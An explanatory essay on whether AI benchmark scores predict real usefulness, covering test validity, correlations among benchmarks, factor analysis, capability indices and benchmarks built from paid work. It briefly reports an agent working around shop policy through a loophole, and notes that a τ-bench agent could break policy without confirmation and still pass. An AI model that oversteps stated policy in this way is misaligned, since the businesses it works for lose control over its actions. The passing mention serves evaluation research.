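# Do benchmark scores predict how useful AI systems are? Validity, undisclosed training data and undisclosed test methods

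## What is a benchmark score supposed to predict?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that poor results on a US defence agency's speech test in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and that a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it.

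Benchmark scores now also matter to people outside AI research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as central to the marketing of new models and to the EU's AI Act, which uses them to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), rankings on public leaderboards inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. Nearly all of these readers want to know how a model will do at something other than the test questions, so they are using the scores to make a prediction, usually without stating it.

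### From a task to a leaderboard

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built one of the best-known benchmarks, MMLU, out of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One mathematics item invents some units: 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. How many daps equal 42 baps? The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. (42 baps make 70 yaps, and 70 yaps make 40 daps, so the answer is C.)

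The model receives this question through a harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits used to give the test. The MMLU harness starts with a line naming the subject, adds up to five solved examples, then gives the question and ends with the word "Answer". The model produces a probability for each of the letters A to D, and the most likely letter counts as its choice. The grader is whatever decides whether an answer is correct, which here is an answer key. The score is the percentage of right answers over about 14,000 questions, and random guessing scores 25%. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, or about 37.7% when the harness left out the solved examples.

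Many newer benchmarks test agents, models that act through software over many steps. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has the agent handle customer service for a simulated shop. In one task, a second language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. Shop policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If Davis has to choose between the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. The agent can read the policy and look up and change orders, but it has to find out what she wants by talking to her. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the shop's database matches the single correct final state, in which the bottle is returned and nothing else has changed. It also searches the agent's messages for the two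 amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores zero if the database doesn't match or either amount is missing.

This grader is fast and consistent, but it can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by issuing the return without asking Davis to confirm, and still pass. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor because it had found a loophole that left the customer better off.

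An average score hides how much a model's reliability varies from task to task. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks, but the chance that it would complete the same task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance on each independent attempt, that figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so the model must have managed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. A shop could work with that if it knew which tasks were which, but the average doesn't show this.

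Leaderboards average scores again, across several benchmarks. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its index combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. A company that only wants a model for coding has no particular reason to use those weights. Artificial Analysis does run every model through the same harness. Other collections mix results from different testers, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the outside scores in the research group Epoch AI's database generally do not come from the same harness for every model.

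### Capability and usefulness

MMLU and τ-bench measure capability, which is what a model can do under the conditions of the test. Usefulness is how much better a person or organisation reaches its goal with the AI system than without it. Measuring usefulness therefore requires comparing results with and without the system, and benchmarks normally don't include that comparison.

An invented office shows how much this matters. A clerk needs 30 minutes to write a certain letter. With a model she spends 20 minutes checking its draft, and if the draft is bad she writes the letter herself. When the model succeeds with probability p, the average letter costs 20 + 30(1 − p) minutes. At 60% success that comes to 32 minutes, so the office should not use the model at all. At 70% it comes to 29 minutes, a saving of one minute. Now suppose that in another office checking takes only 5 minutes. The same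 two success rates bring the letter down to 17 and 14 minutes. In general the model saves time only if p is larger than the checking time divided by the writing time, which is two thirds in one office and one sixth in the other. (This assumes that the clerk catches every bad draft, which is generous.)

People also tend to use AI differently from how benchmarks test it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports from the group's polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Most benchmarks give the model a whole task that is narrow and clearly defined.

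### Rank, level and gain

Suppose model A scores 60% on a benchmark and model B scores 70%. A buyer could draw a conclusion about rank (B will be better at our work), level (B will succeed about 70% of the time) or gain (moving from A to B will give about ten more successes per hundred tasks). One of these conclusions can be true while another is false, as three invented workplaces show.

| Workplace | A succeeds | B succeeds | Rank | Level | Gain |
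|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law office | 20% | 22% | holds | fails | fails |
| Call centre | 66% | 64% | fails | roughly holds | fails |
| Translation agency | 30% | 40% | holds | fails | holds |

Rank is the easiest thing for a benchmark to predict correctly. If the predicted gain is right, so is the rank, and if both levels are exactly right, so is everything else in the table. The reverse does not hold, as the law office picked the better model and still has a tool that fails four times out of five. Even a correctly predicted gain in successes does not show how much those successes are worth. Replacing A with B adds ten points for both clerks. The clerk who checks for 20 minutes should ignore A but saves a minute per letter with B, while the clerk who checks for 5 minutes saves three more minutes per letter with B than with A.

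Score levels can also change for reasons unrelated to the models being tested. In August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of its tests, scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the same.

Gain is even harder to predict, because equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in ability. On a four-option test, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers, and a score of 70% to knowing 60%, so a ten-point gap in scores reflects a gap of about thirteen points in knowledge. That distortion is easy to correct, but the online essay *General capability* raises a more serious possibility, that benchmark data may be only ordinal, meaning that they show which model is better but not by how much. If so, we can't use benchmark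 points to measure how fast AI is improving.

### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before AI researchers did. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes several ways to justify a test, two of which matter most here.

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome. To estimate it, a tester gives the test, then measures the outcome and computes the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely the two move together. The test does not have to resemble the outcome. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may still forecast something the employer does care about. By this standard, a puzzle benchmark that looks nothing like office work would be a good guide to office work if its scores correlated with job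 performance.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It becomes an issue as soon as somebody gives the score a name such as "anxiety" or "reasoning". Suppose scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. To predict sweating, one needs only that correlation and the conditions of the study. But if the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a sceptic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. To settle this, the tester should check that scores also correlate with other signs of anxiety, such as friends' ratings of tenseness, and not with things that ambition would predict, such as career aims.

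A buyer who knew how well benchmark scores correlated with performance on its own work would not need constructs, but buyers rarely know this. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about counsellors, who have to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test. A firm choosing a model for its own contracts is in the same position. It reasons that the benchmark measures legal reasoning and that the contracts need legal reasoning, and either step could be wrong.

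Defenders of benchmarks can argue that the outcome used to check a test may be a worse measure than the test itself. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt, and later came to trust thermometers more than touch. So a benchmark score is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with users' impressions of a model.

### How often is the higher scorer better on the job?

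A correlation of 0.5 or 0.8 means little to most people, but there is a way to turn it into odds. Assume that test scores and job performance are jointly normal, which roughly means that each follows a bell curve and that the two scatter evenly around a straight line. Pick two models at random. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, worked out the probability that the one with the higher score also does better on the job:

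P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be read geometrically. The difference between the two models' scores and the difference between their job results also have correlation r. After rescaling, these differences behave like the shadows that one random point casts on two lines crossing at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The higher scorer does worse on the job when the shadows land on opposite sides of the crossing, which happens with probability θ/180°. At r = 0.5 the angle is 60°, so the higher scorer is better at the job about 67% of the time. At r = 0.8 the angle is about 37° and the figure is about 80%. Reaching 90% takes a correlation of 0.95, according to the table in Wuensch (2015), in *CL*. For comparison, fathers' and sons' heights correlated at 0.40 in a classic data set, which means the taller of two fathers has the taller son about 63% of the time.

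These odds are for two models picked at random, but buyers choose from shortlists, which tend to contain models with similar scores. Under the same assumptions with r = 0.8, the higher scorer is better about 97% of the time if the two scores are two standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among the models), and about 59% of the time if they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The second figure is probably closer to the odds in most real decisions.

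The formula also covers only rank. Halving every model's success rate on the job would change neither r nor the odds. A study that reports only a high correlation therefore does not establish level or gain.

### How much do benchmark makers check?

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the benchmark's design captured what users want counted as evidence. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness".

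Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as their worked example. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They are less comfortable when readers treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning", and buyers make that kind of inference.

Just 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. To see what that omission can cost, go back to models A and B and suppose that their 60% and 70% came from 50 tasks, the size of τ-bench's airline section. The standard error of the difference is then about 9.5 points, so a ten-point lead could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks it would be about 2 points and the lead would be solid. (This treats the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the models task by task usually narrows the error.)

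The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, and its reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article. A benchmark published without evidence of validity may still be valid, but readers of its scores have to make the case for validity themselves.

Secrecy can make that argument harder to supply, even for a well-designed test. If a developer does not disclose its training data, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model worked out the answers or had seen them in training. Bean and colleagues consider this problem, known as contamination, likely even when developers act in good faith. If the developer does not disclose how it ran the test, outsiders cannot tell how much of the score is due to the model and how much to a harness that their own staff may never use.

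## Do models that do well on one benchmark do well on others?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made a strong case for trusting benchmark rankings, although Quanta Magazine reports that he considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual complaints, including that accuracy on one dataset tends not to carry over to another. But he argues that the ranking of models does carry over, at least in the field where researchers have checked most carefully. If so, a benchmark could help a buyer compare models even when its scores don't predict how accurate they will be elsewhere.

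### Rankings on ImageNet

Hardt's best evidence comes from image recognition. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so the models might have become good only at those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a second test set built to check this. The researchers collected photos from the same website and a similar period as the originals, followed the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images.

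The models scored lower on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 points. The original leader fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed, though. AlexNet stayed in 64th place, and the original leader dropped to third, but it had been only 0.4 points ahead of the model that replaced it.

Each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new set, which would not have happened if years of tuning had only taught the models about particular test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the 11.7-point drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched new images to old ones, leaving only about 3.6 points unexplained. An unintended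 difference in how photos are picked can apparently lower every model's score by about eight points while barely changing the ranking.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset the same size as ImageNet (1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each) but otherwise as unlike it as they could make it. The classes are different and arbitrary, and a program picked the pictures by their web captions, with no human labelling. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch, and all nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, at about 40% for AlexNet (57% on ImageNet) and about 60% for the best design (85% on ImageNet). The gap between the two shrank from 28 points to 20, but on both datasets the best design's accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's.

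This impressive result is about network designs. Each design was trained afresh on the new dataset, whereas a company that licenses a language model takes it with whatever training it has already had. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to scores used as measures of a model's capabilities.

### Language models arrive differently prepared

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. Developers train these models on different and often secret data, so a worse model may be better prepared for a particular test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that such preparation distorts comparisons even when nobody has trained on the test questions themselves.

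*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared how 24 benchmarks rank 61 open models. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, tau averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ordered about 76% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training on practice examples for each benchmark before testing it. Average tau rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

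Even between the two mathematics benchmarks in the set, tau was only 0.55 before the extra training and 0.84 after it. So the original disagreements don't seem to be explained entirely by some models being better at mathematics and others at medicine. The two benchmarks also differ in format, though, and the extra training would have helped with that too. The higher figures are relevant to a firm that plans to train a model further on its own tasks, and the lower ones to a firm that will use the model as it comes. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the results could be different for frontier models.

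Another problem with combining many tests into one ranking is that adding new models can reverse the order of two existing ones, even if neither has changed. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tests. Model A beats model B on two of them and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tests but place between B and A on the third. A's average rises to 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B leads. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose how much weight each test gets.

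Even so, benchmarks agree far more than they would by chance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and pairs from different categories agree nearly as well as pairs from the same one. The 0.73 can't be compared directly with Zhang and colleagues' 0.52, because the two statistics have different scales. If scores are jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks order a random pair of models the same way about 77% of the time, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues found for models as released.

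### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is the standard way to check whether many correlated tests reflect one underlying ability or several. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have mean zero and standard deviation one, then computes the correlation between each pair of columns.

Take three invented benchmarks. Algebra and coding correlate at 0.72, algebra and history at 0.63, and coding and history at 0.56. A one-factor model assumes that each score is a multiple of a single hidden quantity f, plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the other tests:

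z = λf + ε

The multiplier λ is the benchmark's loading. Under this model, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for history reproduce all three correlations exactly (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for algebra and coding). Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance it has in common with the others, which is 81% for algebra, 64% for coding and 49% for history.

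If the analyst adds a debugging test that also has a loading of 0.8, it should correlate with coding at 0.64. If the actual correlation is 0.80, one factor leaves 0.16 unexplained, and the analyst may add a second factor on which only coding and debugging load.

Real data always contain some leftovers of this kind by chance, so analysts need a rule for when to stop adding factors. In parallel analysis, they generate random tables of the same size and keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in 95% of the random tables. Other rules give different numbers of factors. Among the earlier studies that Zhu reviews, one found three factors in language models' scores and another found eight.

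A dominant factor is not necessarily a single ability. Among children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both grow with age. Newer and larger language models are likewise better at many things, so several separate abilities could improve together and look like one.

### One dominant factor, and a little more

Zhu applied these methods to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. After removing entries with few test results, he had 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results are based on those 96.

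Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. By the earlier conversion, two benchmarks would order a random pair of configurations the same way about 80% of the time. Parallel analysis kept one factor. The first component accounted for as much variation as 9.5 average benchmarks, above the random threshold of 1.8, while the second accounted for only 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Zhu still extracted three factors to see how dominant the first was, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. The first of the three accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

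A curve fitted to release dates accounts for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu subtracted from every score what release date would predict and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The uncertainty interval on this drop includes zero, and the drop is larger (24.1 points) if each model counts only once. Newer models are better, so removing the date trend also removes real progress. But buyers already know the release dates, so a leaderboard that mostly separates old models from new ones is little help in choosing among recent releases.

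Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning their tasks imitate paid or practical work. One is GDPval, which compares models' work on professional assignments. The other three cover command-line work and customer service, and two of them are descendants of τ-bench. If these four measured a distinct ability to do jobs, they should form their own factor once the date trend is removed, but parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu forced the data into three factors, the four did group together, but it's hard to call theirs a job-skills factor because a general-knowledge test loaded on it more heavily than two of them did.

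Zhu also hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using their plain average and then using three factor scores. He fitted everything on four fifths of the configurations and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this until he had predicted every configuration. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the variance is 1.

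The finding that several factors predict better than one index is compatible with the finding of no separate economic factor. Parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it is large. With 96 configurations, the factor has to account for more variation than one and a half benchmarks do, but a much smaller one can improve predictions. Here the extra factors cut the unexplained variance from about 23% to 19%, which is enough to improve forecasts reliably but too little to pass the threshold. The gain was also slightly larger on average for the eight other benchmarks (0.048) than for the economic ones. The twelve benchmarks therefore contain more information than their average does, but these results don't show that the extra information is economic.

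Even this modest gain calls for caution, for two reasons. First, when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, he kept the other three in the data, so he did not test whether academic benchmarks alone can predict economic ones. Second, the gain depends on the forecasting method. It appears with ridge regression and a similar method, which predict a score as a weighted sum of the inputs. With tree-based methods, which split the models into groups and average within each group, three factors do worse than the average by about 0.2. The tree-based methods fit worse overall, probably because 96 configurations do not leave many per group, but the analysis plan had not specified which method would count.

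Kearns (2025) had earlier found a similar pattern, with model size in place of release date, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The paper analysed a public leaderboard of open models, whose sizes are known. In a plain factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted results on unseen tests better than methods based on scaling laws, the formulas that forecast performance from size.

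Neither study shows that language models lack a general ability. Larger and newer models could be better at nearly everything, and a single factor would then fairly summarize a real trend. But when choosing between two models of similar size and age, the correlations that matter are those that remain after removing that trend, and they are lower than the headline correlations.

### A single index

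The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, turns the dominant factor into a product. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks with item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The calculation assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses them together so that this formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

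expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. No model has to be tested on every benchmark. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 put both models and all three benchmarks on the same scale.

This makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even if no single benchmark was ever suitable for both. The index can also be used to predict a model's scores on particular benchmarks, which vary a lot. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. A buyer could not use the index value to predict the model's success rate on a task whose difficulty nobody has measured.

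Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. The size of a gain on the index is harder to interpret. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of GPT-5 at 150. *General capability* points out that the spacing between scores comes from the statistical model's assumptions, much as it does for IQ.

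Using a single scale also assumes that the same capability makes a model good at every benchmark. The four-axis version relaxes this assumption by estimating several capabilities. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) takes another approach and changes the weights, learning them from preferences between models.

### Why agreement falls among close competitors

High correlations between benchmarks partly reflect how varied the tested models are. Almost any two benchmarks will put a 2025 model above a 2019 one. One of Epoch AI's data sets runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI expects the first to show higher correlations simply because its models are more varied.

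Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and its size is easy to work out. Suppose that scores on benchmarks X and Y correlate at 0.8 across all models and that both have a standard deviation of 1. We can then write Y as 0.8 times X plus unrelated scatter with a standard deviation of 0.6 (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Now look only at a group of models whose X scores have half the spread. The part of Y that X predicts has a standard deviation of 0.4 in this group, but the scatter is still 0.6. The total is √(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.72, so the correlation is 0.4/0.72, or about 0.55. More generally, if the group has a fraction u of the original spread, a correlation of r becomes

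r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

In the full set, the two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time. With the same benchmarks, agreement falls to 69% in the group with half the spread and to 60% in the group with a quarter of the spread, where the correlation is 0.32.

Something like this probably happens on real leaderboards. When Zhu grouped 409 configurations by their factor scores, they split into 302 older, weaker ones (average Artificial Analysis index 13.7) and 107 newer, stronger ones (average 37.1). Different benchmarks easily rank the same group higher, but most buyers of frontier models are choosing within the stronger group.

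The same arithmetic applies when a study tests only a few leading models and finds a weak correlation between a benchmark and some outcome. The benchmark might still be informative across a wider range of models.

Saturation narrows the range further. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, *When AI benchmarks plateau*, which found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. If the leading models all score around 95% on a 200-question test and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 2.2 points, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that one is better. That test could still correlate highly with others across all models, because it still separates weak models from strong ones.

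A benchmark can also be nearly saturated even when reported scores look low. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists recheck answers that graders had marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Most of the audited failures came from bad reference answers, grading errors or unclear questions. After the physicists corrected or dropped the flawed items, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad and difficult academic test, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Dropping items may account for some of that rise. But if many of the remaining "failures" are faults in the test, further differences between top models will partly reflect which ones happen to match the faulty answers.

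### From commonsense tests to nearby tasks

Most of this evidence concerns broad sets of benchmarks, but in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined whether tests of a single ability, commonsense reasoning, predict results on other tasks that seem to need it. They tested 23 open models on four popular commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks, such as working out what a character falsely believes, recognising sarcasm, or judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

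The commonsense benchmarks predicted results fairly well on two of the tasks, a false-belief task and a physical-events task called TRIP. WinoGrande, which tests what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task. Correlations with the other tasks were inconsistent, and several were negative for a task about what speakers imply. On average, a model's rank changed by six places between a commonsense benchmark and a task, which is not much better than the roughly 7.7 places expected if the 23 models were shuffled at random.

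Small tests are a better explanation here than range restriction, which is not an obvious problem because the models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The task on reading emotions had only 31 items, so a model with 60% accuracy would have a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. Noise of that size is enough to change the models' rankings.

Gevers and Daelemans also checked whether commonsense scores predicted anything beyond what general ability did. Once they controlled for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, no correlation was statistically significant, though a check with 23 models could easily have missed a real effect. In a separate test, they predicted the results of model families they had left out, and commonsense scores improved the predictions for false beliefs and TRIP. The results probably mean that these benchmarks help predict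 a few similar tasks, but that the label "commonsense" is a bad guide to which ones. Overall, benchmarks from a task's supposed domain predicted results on it no better than benchmarks from other domains.

Revising the benchmarks did not help either. The study included a revised version of each, with flawed items removed or sentences rephrased. Three revisions roughly preserved the original rankings. The fourth, a rephrased WinoGrande, changed the rankings and was much worse at predicting false beliefs, with a correlation of 0.35. Fixing a benchmark's flaws makes it easier to defend, but these results are some evidence that this alone does not improve its predictions.

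### Agreement between benchmarks and performance at work

The "downstream tasks" in that study were short multiple-choice tests, and Zhu's prediction test was also limited to one leaderboard. Benchmark tasks tend to be narrower and more clearly defined than jobs, and developers have strong reasons to train models for them. Models that do well on one benchmark could therefore do well on others partly because they are good at taking benchmarks.

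Suppose each benchmark score depends on three things: ability that helps at work, test-taking skill that helps on every benchmark but not at work, and a remainder specific to that benchmark. Suppose also that the remainder always accounts for 20% of the variance in scores, and that job performance depends only on the first.

| Variance from work ability | Variance from test-taking skill | Correlation between benchmarks | Correlation with job performance | Higher scorer is better at the job |
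|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 65% |

The benchmarks agree equally well in every row, and factor analysis would find one dominant factor each time. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not reveal which row is true. Much test-taking skill, such as following instructions exactly, is arguably useful at work as well, in which case the truth would be closer to the top row. To find out which row is true, researchers need to compare benchmark scores with how well models do actual work.

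## Do benchmark scores predict how well AI does paid work on its own?

Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from tasks people are paid to do. A model gets a brief and some files, works alone, and produces a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a floor plan or a video. These benchmarks leave out much of what makes a job difficult, but they are closer to paid work than multiple-choice questions are. Many of the same models have also been tested on ordinary benchmarks, so we can check how well those scores predict performance on these work tasks.

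### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience devised the tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, count 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public. In one task, an account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote in Excel from a price list. The quote has to meet World Health Organization standards, which the model is expected to find online. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

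Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

The 74% is how often the model's work won or tied against a professional's, not the share of office tasks it can do. Two equally good professionals would each win about as often as the other, so neither would get near 100% unless they often tied. If each tie counts as half a win, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 67%. A score of 50% would match the professionals, so by this measure the model was already ahead of them on these tasks. But an expert can prefer a report that contains an error a client would not forgive, and a report that narrowly loses may still be usable. Brand and Burnham also point out that little is known about whether the experts judged the work as paying customers would or relied on superficial features.

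Everything the model needs for a task is either in the brief or can be looked up, and the model can't ask questions or get feedback partway through. There are no irrelevant files to sort through or company policies to follow. Some tasks have also become easier over time. About 5% are written as if from a date that has now passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web search can use information published since then.

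Patwardhan and colleagues also analyse how much time and money a model could save if a person oversees it. The savings depend heavily on how long checking takes. If an expert redoes the whole seven-hour task whenever the model's output is worse than a professional's, a model with a 74% success rate saves 60% of the expert's time when checking takes one hour, but only 17% when it takes four.

### The Remote Labor Index

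The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. According to Brand and Burnham, the average project took 29 hours and cost the client $600. The freelancers had each worked at least 2,000 hours on the platform.

Human judges compare the model's deliverable with the freelancer's, as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the model's work at least as good. Judges must be able to assess the result by looking or listening, so the test is weighted towards design, architecture, video, audio and 3D modelling, and leaves out most other remote work. As in GDPval, the model doesn't talk with the client.

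When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models: 15.8% (38 projects) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Some failed projects nearly pass. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. The project counts as a failure, the same as if Fable 5 had submitted no files.

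### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built *Agents' Last Exam* to get broader coverage without paying human judges. More than 250 experts contributed projects from their own careers that had taken them days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, which the researchers derived from the US government's classification of occupations. The main results come from the roughly 150 tasks that are public.

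The agent works on a virtual computer with professional software, for up to five hours per task. A program then checks its files against the expert's, usually in two steps. If the task is to write cutting instructions for a machine tool, for example, the program may first check that the tool never collides with anything. Any collision makes the score zero, no matter how accurate the rest of the cutting path is. Otherwise, the program gives partial credit for accuracy. A task counts as passed only if the agent gets full marks. For a minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

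The test leaves out open-ended work because a program has to be able to check almost everything. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" as a task but accept "reproduce this existing game", since a program can compare the copy with the original. Clients pay for both of these rather different jobs. The test also leaves out physical work.

GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks in Codex, OpenAI's harness. In Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. None of the three passed any of the 38 hardest tasks. The researchers classified the failures of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach rather than to poor execution. Agents that lacked specialist knowledge tended to write a quick script instead of opening the software an expert would use.

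### Epoch's own jobs

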